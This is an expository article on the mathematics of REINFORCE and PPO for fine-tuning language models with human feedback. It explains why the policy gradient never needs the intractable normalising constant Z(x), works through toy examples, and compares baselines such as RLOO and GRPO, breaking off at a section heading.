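# REINFORCE and PPO for aligning language models, and why they need no sum over all outputs

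## The training objective and the sum over all possible responses

REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are algorithms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and improves using the scores they receive. Developers use both to fine-tune large language models after the initial training on text. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring function assigns it a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score is called the reward.

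The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the scores come from people's preferences. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw model into a product. A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned reward with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, and uses the same family of algorithms.

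RLHF steers the policy towards a probability distribution over responses that has an exact formula. The formula contains a sum over every response the model could write, which no computer can carry out. REINFORCE and PPO never need this sum, but several competing methods, which look like ordinary supervised training with a weight on each example, have to drop, estimate or cancel it.

REINFORCE dates from a 1992 paper by Williams. According to Lambert, the name is an acronym (probably fitted to the word afterwards) for the parts of the update rule: a step size, a reward with an offset subtracted, and a term that links the reward to the parameters behind the sampled output. Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), with a clipping rule that removes the incentive for very large updates. By then researchers were already using reinforcement learning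 on text, mostly with automatic metrics of translation or summary quality as the reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined a pretrained model (GPT-2, with 774 million parameters), a reward model fitted to human choices, and PPO. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method on a larger scale to summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written summary 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, in which OpenAI applied the method to general instructions. Labellers preferred the largest version to plain GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons.

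### The probability of a whole response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens it has produced so far, the network computes one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the response, and repeats until it draws an end-of-text token.

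The probability of a complete response y, made up of tokens y_1 to y_T, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y_1|x) × π_θ(y_2|x, y_1) × … × π_θ(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. A hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 8 × 10^−31, so software adds the probabilities' logarithms instead of multiplying. The network needs only one pass over the text to compute the response's exact probability.

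Each factor in the product sums to one over the vocabulary, so the products sum to one over all complete responses, provided that generation always ends. An ordinary language model is therefore already a normalised distribution over whole responses, and normalising it requires no explicit sum. The difficulty arises when the formula includes a reward for the whole response.

### Reward models

People are poor at giving consistent absolute scores to text. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that they drifted as the policy's output changed. Labellers therefore compare responses, and a statistical model named after Bradley and Terry converts the comparisons into rewards. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers response y_w to response y_l at

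P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. When the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, it wins 95% of the time.

The reward model r is usually a language model whose vocabulary-scoring layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the labelled pairs, which raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. The trained model takes the prompt and the entire response as input and returns one number, with no separate scores for partial responses.

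The loss contains only differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change how well the model fits the data. Developers therefore fix the level by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Ziegler's team had also rescaled the rewards to a variance of one.

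A reward model is also only a rough approximation of human judgement. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so much of the error may be human disagreement. Whatever the source of the error, an algorithm that maximises the reward will also favour responses that the reward model overrates.

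### Why the objective penalises drift

Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for continuing passages of fiction in a positive tone, as judged by a classifier trained on product reviews. Without a penalty for drift, the policy wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive on average. The policy still wrote gibberish when they added a bonus for varied output.

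That reward never measured coherence, which may explain the failure. But Stiennon and colleagues found a related failure with a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries, the same task the policies were trained to do. They trained policies with progressively weaker penalties and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

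The standard remedy is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model π_ref, and a charge for moving away from it. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π_θ

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The average runs over the policy's own responses, so the penalty is large when the policy writes things the reference model would almost never write, and much smaller when it stops writing some of what the reference model writes. Swapping the two models gives a different quantity.

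The training objective, averaged over prompts, is then

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of drift. Including the penalty in each response's reward gives the shaped reward r(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), whose average under the policy equals the objective.

Stiennon's team used the penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer. In Ziegler's experiments the penalty also had to keep the text coherent, because labellers judged only style. The case for the penalty is weaker where an automatic check replaces the learned reward, and Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have switched it off. When β is zero, any policy that writes only highest-reward responses is optimal, and the formula below does not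 apply.

### The optimal policy

Suppose that the policy could be any distribution at all, free of the limits of a neural network. The objective then has a unique solution for each prompt:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

The factor π_ref(y|x) is the response's probability before training, so a response that the reference model could never produce stays at zero. The factor exp(r(x,y)/β) multiplies that probability by an amount that grows exponentially with reward, and more steeply for smaller β. The resulting products no longer add up to one, so the formula divides each by their total, Z(x), called the normalising constant or partition function. Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt but differs between prompts.

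A toy case with only three possible responses shows the effect of β:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | π* at β = 10 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Z(x) | | | 1.04 | 1.98 | 7.64 |

The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log π*(y|x) − β log π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x). Put this into the objective for a single prompt, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

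E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ‖π*)

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The remaining KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the best policy and β log Z(x) is the best achievable score. Maximising reward under the penalty therefore means minimising this divergence, and a real network gets as close to π* as its parameters and training allow.

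Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made this formula famous among people who train language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*, but *From r to Q* (2024) credits it to work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 and Levine in 2018. Rafailov and colleagues also point out that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves π* unchanged. Adding it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the arbitrary offset in a reward model's scores does no harm here.

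### Why nobody can compute Z(x)

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 128,000^100, or about 10^511, possible sequences of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The sum requires a probability from the reference model and a score from the reward model for each one. A machine that handled a billion billion responses per second would need about 10^493 seconds for one prompt. Even the 24-token continuations in Ziegler's early experiments, which used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, had about 10^113 possibilities.

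A sum with a huge number of terms can still be estimated by sampling. The expected reward in the objective is a sum over the same responses, and an average over a modest sample estimates it well enough for training. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) writes Z(x) as an average too, the mean of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference model, so we could try to estimate it by sampling too.

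The exponential makes Z(x) hard to estimate by sampling. In one of their summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1 and scaled rewards to a variance of one. Under those settings, a response two standard deviations above average has r/β = 20, so its weight is e^20, or about 485 million. If the reference model writes such a response once in a million tries, and every other response has the average reward of zero, the true Z(x) is about 486. A sample of a thousand responses will miss the rare one 99.9% of the time and give an estimate of exactly 1. If the sample contains it once, the estimate will be about 485,000. Ziegler's team approximated π* by sampling and reweighting in a small test to see how close PPO came to the optimum, but this became impractical once the optimal policy was further from the reference model.

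Even a correct value of Z(x) would not yield a usable model, because sampling from π* token by token would require a similar sum at each step over all possible continuations of the response.

### Three meanings of "normalising"

Papers on this subject use "normalise" for three different operations, and claims about what PPO does or does not normalise make sense only when these are distinguished.

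The softmax normalises over the vocabulary by adding up 128,000 numbers for each token. A graphics processor computes this sum exactly and almost instantly. REINFORCE and PPO depend on this sum as much as any other method does.

Dividing by the sum Z(x) normalises over whole responses. Du and colleagues are referring to this sum when they write that REINFORCE and PPO train a policy "without explicitly normalizing over all outputs". The algorithms can skip it because Z(x) does not depend on the policy's parameters and so contributes nothing to the gradient.

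Programmers rescale rewards within a batch of perhaps a few hundred sampled responses to make the updates less noisy. They subtract the average reward and sometimes divide by the standard deviation. Lambert also calls this kind of subtraction normalising. Du's team uses "in-batch normalization" to mean estimating Z(x) from the responses in a batch, which is unrelated to rescaling rewards.

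## Why the policy gradient does not need the normalising constant

Training adjusts the parameters θ in small steps, each using only the gradient of the objective, which is the list of the objective's derivatives with respect to every parameter. Z(x) does not change with θ, so the gradient can be derived without it.

### From a sum over responses to an average over samples

Take the reward alone first, for a single prompt. Its expected value is a sum over all responses, and only the probabilities in that sum depend on θ:

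E[r(x,y)] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x,y)

∇E[r(x,y)] = Σ_y r(x,y) ∇π_θ(y|x)

The second line cannot be computed in practice because it sums over the same astronomical number of responses as Z(x). Sampling responses from the policy does not directly estimate it either, because it is not an average under the policy, as Shen, Luo and colleagues point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026).

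A rule of calculus repairs this. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇log π_θ = ∇π_θ/π_θ, and therefore ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ. Substituting gives

∇E[r(x,y)] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = E[r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

Each term now has the factor π_θ(y|x), which makes the sum an average over the policy's own responses. The program samples B responses from the policy, computes r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) for each, and takes the mean. For any B, even B = 1, the expected value of this estimate is the exact gradient.

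∇log π_θ(y|x) points in the direction that raises the log-probability of response y fastest, and the reward scales the step. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens, which standard software can compute. The minimal program in Lambert's textbook sums the token log-probabilities of each response, multiplies the total by the response's weight, averages over the batch, flips the sign and passes the result to automatic differentiation.

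In other uses of reinforcement learning, such as robotics, the probability of a sequence of events also includes factors for how the environment behaves. These factors do not depend on θ, so they vanish from the gradient. When a model writes a single response, the environment only appends each token to the text.

### The penalty's own gradient

The drift penalty adds a complication, because the shaped reward contains the policy's own probability:

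s_θ(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Changing θ now changes both the probabilities of the responses and the number attached to each response. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

∇E[s_θ(x,y)] = E[s_θ(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] + E[∇s_θ(x,y)]

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show that the second term is zero. The only part of s_θ that depends on θ is −β log π_θ(y|x), so the term equals −β E[∇log π_θ(y|x)], and

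E[∇log π_θ(y|x)] = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always add up to one, so whatever some responses gain, others lose. Writing J(θ) for the whole objective, penalty included, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[s_θ(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

A program can therefore compute the shaped reward of each sampled response and treat it as a fixed number, as it would an ordinary reward. The calculation uses the reward, the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, but not Z(x).

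The second term vanishes because the penalty is logarithmic. If the reward depended on θ in some other way, this term would usually be nonzero, and a program that ignored it would follow the gradient of a different objective.

### Where the constant goes

The previous section split the objective for one prompt into two parts:

J(θ) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ‖π*)

The first part does not change with θ, so its gradient is zero:

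∇J(θ) = −β ∇KL(π_θ‖π*)

This is the gradient derived above. Each small enough exact policy-gradient step brings the policy closer to π*, even though the program never computes the probability that π* gives to any response. This also holds when we average over prompts, because each prompt's constant has zero gradient.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the identity for any β above zero, provided the rewards have an upper limit, which keeps Z(x) finite.

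Whether the normalising constant drops out depends on the order of the two distributions in that divergence. Weighted-likelihood methods start from KL(π*‖π_θ), and Korbak and colleagues write its gradient with a factor of 1/Z(x) in front. Differentiation would remove Z(x) if it appeared only in an added constant, but it doesn't remove this factor.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a policy can give only three responses, A, B and C, and has one adjustable softmax score (a logit) for each. The reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. With so few responses, Z is easy to calculate:

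Z = 0.5 × e^0 + 0.3 × e^1 + 0.2 × e^2 = 2.793, and log Z = 1.027

The optimal policy is π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Training starts at the reference model, where the penalty is zero and the objective is the average reward, 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. The divergence KL(π_ref‖π*) is 0.327, so the identity gives the same value, 1.027 − 0.327 = 0.7.

The policy gradient uses none of these figures except the probabilities and the rewards. For a softmax, the derivative of log π(y) is 1 − π(y) with respect to the logit of y itself, and −π(j) with respect to the logit of any other response j. A single sampled response therefore gives one of three estimates:

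| Sampled response | Probability | Shaped reward | ∇log π on the logits of A, B, C | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2) | (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2) |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8) | (−1.0, −0.6, +1.6) |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives the exact gradient, (−0.35, +0.09, +0.26). The derivative for each logit can also be computed more quickly as the response's probability times the amount by which its shaped reward exceeds the average. For A, that is 0.5 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.35.

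Adding this gradient to the logits once, with a step size of 1, moves the policy about halfway to the optimum as measured by the divergence:

| | Start | After one step | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B, C | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.375, 0.349, 0.276 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| Shaped reward of A | 0 | 0.288 | 1.027 |
| Shaped reward of B | 1 | 0.848 | 1.027 |
| Shaped reward of C | 2 | 1.678 | 1.027 |
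| Mean shaped reward (the objective) | 0.700 | 0.867 | 1.027 |
| KL(π_θ‖π*) | 0.327 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Gradient | (−0.350, +0.090, +0.260) | (−0.217, −0.007, +0.224) | (0, 0, 0) |

The first step raised B to 0.349, above its optimal probability of 0.292, and the next gradient already pushes it slightly down.

### A policy with a constant of its own

The derivation relied on a policy whose probabilities the program can compute and differentiate. Suppose instead that a network read a whole response and assigned it a score f_θ(x,y), with no token probabilities, and that the policy were defined as exp(f_θ(x,y))/Z_θ(x). Machine-learning researchers call this an energy-based model. Its constant depends on θ, and

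∇log π_θ(y|x) = ∇f_θ(x,y) − ∇log Z_θ(x)

The last term is the average of ∇f_θ over all the model's responses, and it does not drop out. In the three-response example, the logits are the scores f_θ, and the entries −π(j) come from their normalising constant. Leaving these entries out would change the first gradient from (−0.35, +0.09, +0.26) to (0, +0.3, +0.4), which raises the logits of B and C too evenly and never lowers A's.

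The missing term is easy to compute for three responses, but with 10^511 developers would have to estimate it from samples. An energy-based model over whole texts has no token probabilities to sample from, so they would have to use slow approximate sampling.

The problem does not arise for a language model because its only normalising constants that depend on θ are the softmax sums over the vocabulary, which the software can differentiate exactly.

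### What remains of Z(x)

The previous section rearranged the formula for π* to give the reward. Subtracting the penalty from that reward leaves β log Z(x), so every response has the same shaped reward under the optimal policy. A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but the last column of the table shows that their shaped rewards are all 1.027. Moving probability from one response to another would gain nothing, so the gradient is zero.

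Before the policy reaches the optimum, the shaped reward varies between outputs, and its mean is below β log Z(x) by exactly β KL(π_θ‖π*). The mean is therefore a lower bound on β log Z(x) that tightens as the policy improves. Someone watching a run can see the mean rise but cannot tell how far it is from its maximum without knowing Z(x), so an objective of 0.867 could be nearly optimal or far from it.

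The mean shaped reward is also the natural baseline. Since ∇log π_θ averages to zero, subtracting any number b from the shaped reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the response it is applied to:

E[(s_θ(x,y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] = E[s_θ(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)]

In the example, the average estimate is (−0.35, +0.09, +0.26) whether b is 0.7, 1.027 or 50. A poor choice of b makes individual estimates noisier but does not bias them. The same cancellation removes the extra term that the product rule produces from the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) writes this term as a −1 added to the reward, then folds it into the baseline.

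Rafailov and colleagues connect baselines to the normalising constant. They say that leaving the constant out of PPO's reward does not change the optimum but can make the gradient very noisy. A learned value function can be used in its place, though it can be hard to train. Earlier projects instead subtracted the reward of a human-written response, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as essentially a one-sample estimate of the normalising term. This description holds if the human text resembles a draw from the reference model, because the one-sample estimate of Z(x) is exp(r(x,y)/β), and β times its logarithm is r(x,y). As an estimate of β log Z(x), this is too low on average. In the example, single draws from the reference model average 0.7, against a true value of 1.027, but a baseline does not need to be exact.

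That tolerance matters because Z(x) can be far harder to estimate than the mean reward. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) consider rewards that follow a standard normal distribution under the reference model, with β = 0.1, and calculate that a usable estimate of Z(x) would take about 10^40 samples. The mean reward needs only 100 samples for a standard error of 0.1. In this case β log Z(x) is 5 and the mean shaped reward at the start of training is 0, so the baseline is initially far from the constant. It still works because it only has to be close to the shaped rewards of the policy's current responses.

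An error in the constant does more damage in methods that use it as part of a target. Matrenok and colleagues train the policy by regression, minimising the squared error between β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and r(x,y) − β log Z(x). If 0.7 replaces 1.027 in the example, and the training responses come from the reference model, the best-fitting policy becomes (0.225, 0.322, 0.453) instead of (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), and more data would not correct it. Matrenok and colleagues transform the rewards so that the constant has a known value. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar squared loss that replaces the constant with an estimated baseline for each prompt, and has to account for the error in that estimate.

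### The same calculation as Bayesian inference

Statisticians avoided normalising constants this way long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of the evidence, then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses. That sum, the probability of the evidence, is often impossible to compute. Variational inference replaces the exact answer with an adjustable distribution and maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of the sum. The bound falls short of the true value by the KL divergence from the adjustable distribution to the exact answer, so raising the bound brings the two distributions closer together.

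Levine presents reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference, building on work by Todorov, Kappen, Ziebart and others. He gives each action a yes-or-no variable for whether it was optimal, sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward), which requires rewards to be zero or negative, and asks which actions are likely given that every answer was "yes". Maximising the lower bound on the log-probability that every answer is "yes" by gradient ascent gives the ordinary policy gradient, except that each action's reward is reduced by the action's log-probability.

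*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies the idea to language models. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(x,y)/β) acts as the likelihood, π* is the exact posterior, and Z(x) is the probability of the evidence. The training objective divided by β is the lower bound on log Z(x). In one example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, Z is then the probability that a random text from the reference model is inoffensive, and π* is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

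On this reading, the penalty restrains training and also turns reward maximisation into matching a definite distribution, which gives it a second justification. The reading also distinguishes two ways training can fail, through a badly chosen target or a poor approximation of a good one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without the penalty, while matching a target distribution works well without reinforcement learning. The first claim looks weaker now that many developers of reasoning models train without the penalty. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view offers little guidance on settings and does not explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

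Three other reservations concern the scope of the equivalence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts it for training that converges under an explicit penalty, but doubts that the formal result holds when developers limit drift by stopping early or by relying on PPO's limit on each step. Levine warns that when the environment is partly random, the simplest version of the inference treats chance outcomes as something the policy can influence, and so favours risky actions. Writing a single response involves no such randomness, but a model that calls outside tools may face it. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds a shortcoming in Levine's framing as an account of learning to control an unknown system, since a formula for the best distribution does not show how to discover which responses are good.

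### Responses the policy never samples

Replacing the sum with a sample introduces noise. Halving the typical error takes four times as many sampled responses. In the three-response example, half of all single draws give a gradient estimate of zero, and a fifth give one several times too large. Lambert notes that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse, with most of them 0 or 1.

A subtler problem is that if the policy never samples a response, that response's reward never enters the gradient estimate. Its probability can then change only through updates on other responses. When the example policy samples B alone, the update lowers C's logit by 0.2, although C has the highest reward of the three. Over many samples, the draws of C more than make up for this, unless C is so rare that it is never drawn.

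In the previous section's example, the reference model writes a high-reward response once in a million tries, but π* gives it a probability of 99.8%. At the start of training, the exact derivative with respect to that response's logit would be about 0.000002, and almost every batch of a thousand responses would not contain it. So the rare response that makes a sampled estimate of Z(x) unreliable also prevents the policy gradient from reaching π* in practice. A real network shares its parameters across responses, so learning from similar, more common ones may make the rare one more likely, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

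### Training without the penalty

The direct derivation never divides by β, so it also holds when β = 0. The shaped reward is then just the reward, and the gradient is E[r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)], the plain form of REINFORCE. Williams's original algorithm had this form, so it involved no normalising constant.

Z(x) is undefined at β = 0 because its formula contains r(x,y)/β. In the three-response example, it grows from 2.8 at β = 1 to 97 million at β = 0.1 and about 10^86 at β = 0.01. But β log Z(x) stays finite. It is 1.84 at β = 0.1 and 1.98 at β = 0.01, and it approaches 2, the highest reward, as β approaches 0.

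Without the penalty (β = 0), the objective no longer has a unique target. Dymetman examines rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Every policy that always answers correctly then scores 1, whether it keeps the reference model's full variety of correct answers or repeats a single one. When β is positive and shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the varied policy, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers with their relative proportions unchanged.

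A very small β may not protect variety either, if the network cannot reach π*. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies on a problem with five possible answers, three of them correct. The first is right 93% of the time and nearly preserves the reference model's proportions among correct answers. The second is right 98% of the time but gives 88% of its probability to a single answer. By his figures, the objective ranks the second policy higher once β falls below about 0.064. He proposes that this preference explains why models trained on automatically checked answers become more accurate on a single attempt, but can become less likely than the original model to succeed at least once in many attempts. His evidence is mathematical analysis and a toy experiment, so whether the same mechanism accounts for the loss of variety in large models remains open.

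## Running REINFORCE and choosing its baseline

A program that runs REINFORCE repeats the same steps until training ends:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample k responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every response with the reward model or the automatic check. If there is a drift penalty, subtract it to get the shaped reward.
4. Subtract a baseline from each score. The result is the response's advantage.
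5. Multiply each advantage by the gradient of the response's log-probability, and average over the batch.
6. Move the parameters a small step in that direction, discard the responses and start again with the updated policy.

*Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) describes a small run in which the policy generated eight responses of up to 512 tokens to each school mathematics problem. Each response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for following the required format. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,024 responses as a typical batch, which covers 256 prompts with k = 4 responses per prompt.

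The log-probability covers only the response's tokens, not the prompt's. Responses cut off at the length limit have no end-of-text token, and a reward model may score them unpredictably. Lambert recommends scoring only finished responses and giving the others a fixed penalty.

### Treating the response as one action

Reinforcement learning usually deals with sequences of actions. In that view each token is an action, and the gradient weights each token by G_t, the total reward that arrives from that token onwards:

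Σ_t G_t ∇log π_θ(y_t|x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The gradient term for a token can leave out rewards that came before it, because the token could not have influenced them. Shen and colleagues prove that this does not change the expected gradient.

When the only reward comes after the last token and is not discounted for arriving late, G_t equals r(x,y) for every token. The sum then simplifies to r(x,y) ∇log π_θ(y|x), which is also the estimate for treating the whole response as a single action. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF. The two estimates would differ with a discount, but Lambert reports that virtually all RLHF software applies none.

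The token view and the single-action view differ slightly when a drift penalty is applied to each token. In the token view, a token's weight excludes the penalties on earlier tokens, so the weights vary along the response. In the single-action view, the program adds all the penalties into one score for the whole response. Both views give the same expected gradient.

The drawback is that every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too, and only averaging over many responses corrects this. Ahmadian and colleagues think this noise is tolerable because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, unlike the randomly initialised policies of earlier reinforcement learning. Their argument applies less well to models that call tools or browse the web over many steps.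 Lambert notes that separate decisions in these settings have different long-term consequences.

### How much noise a baseline removes

The previous section's example had responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Here, the variance of a single-sample estimate means its average squared distance from the exact gradient, summed over the three logits. Without a baseline, the average squared length of the estimates is 1.018 and the squared length of the exact gradient is 0.198, so the variance is 0.82. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.7 from each reward reduces the variance to 0.25.

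| Rewards of A, B, C | Variance without a baseline | Variance with the mean reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 75 | 0.25 |

The second row adds 10 to every reward. The absolute level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so both rows describe the same preferences. But without a baseline, a draw of A now produces the estimate (+5, −3, −2), which pushes the model strongly towards A, the worst response. Draws of B and C cancel this push on average, but it takes about 300 draws without the baseline to match the precision of a single draw with it.

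The best constant to subtract differs slightly from the mean reward because it gives more weight to responses with long gradients. In this example, a baseline of 1.01 would lower the variance to 0.19. Finding the best baseline would require the length of each response's gradient, so most methods use an estimate of the mean reward instead.

Carrino and colleagues trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters without a baseline, using raw rewards, then repeated the training with rewards measured relative to other responses to the same prompt. Relative rewards gave all three models higher average scores across five English mathematics benchmarks. The largest model's average was 38.3% with relative rewards, 30.9% with raw rewards and 32.8% before this training. Because the raw rewards were never negative, training on them never directly lowered the probability of a sampled response. The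 relative version also rescaled the rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

### Estimating the mean reward

In practice, the policy's mean reward for a prompt is unknown and has to be estimated. The main methods estimate it differently, and some also rescale the result. Below, r_i is the reward of the i-th of k responses to one prompt.

| Method | Advantage of response i |
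|---|---|
| Moving average | r_i − average reward over training so far |
| ReMax | r_i − reward of the greedy response |
| RLOO | r_i − (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j |
| Dr. GRPO | r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_k) |
| GRPO | (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_k)) / std(r_1, …, r_k) |
| REINFORCE++ | (r_i − batch mean) / batch std |

The moving average takes almost no extra computation and works with one response per prompt. It removes an arbitrary offset in the rewards but ignores differences between prompts. Suppose the policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, and the moving average is 0.5. Nearly every response to the easy problem then gets a positive advantage, and nearly every response to the hard one gets a negative advantage, regardless of how it compares with other attempts at the same problem. The expected gradient is still correct, but most of each update is noise.

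ReMax uses a baseline specific to the prompt. The policy generates one extra response by taking the most probable token at every step, and the program subtracts that response's reward from the sampled response's reward. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the name combines REINFORCE with argmax, the mathematical term for picking the maximum. The baseline introduces no bias because the greedy response depends on the prompt and the policy but not on the sampled response. However, ReMax has to generate an extra response that is used only for the baseline, and that response's reward may be far from the mean. In the three-response example, the greedy response is A, with a reward of 0, so the variance stays at 0.82. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the variance, because the baseline would also rise by 10.

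RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples k responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other k − 1 as the baseline for each response. All k responses contribute to the gradient, and the estimate stays unbiased because the responses are sampled independently. Kool and colleagues proposed the estimator in 2019. Ahmadian and colleagues brought it to RLHF and found it much more effective than the moving average, though it requires more sampling.

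How well it works depends on k, because an average of few rewards is itself noisy. In the three-response example, the variance of the gradient averaged over k samples is:

| k | No baseline | RLOO | Exact mean reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With two samples, RLOO does no better here than no baseline, although it would still protect against an offset of 10. With eight samples, it comes close to the exact mean.

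### Group means with and without rescaling

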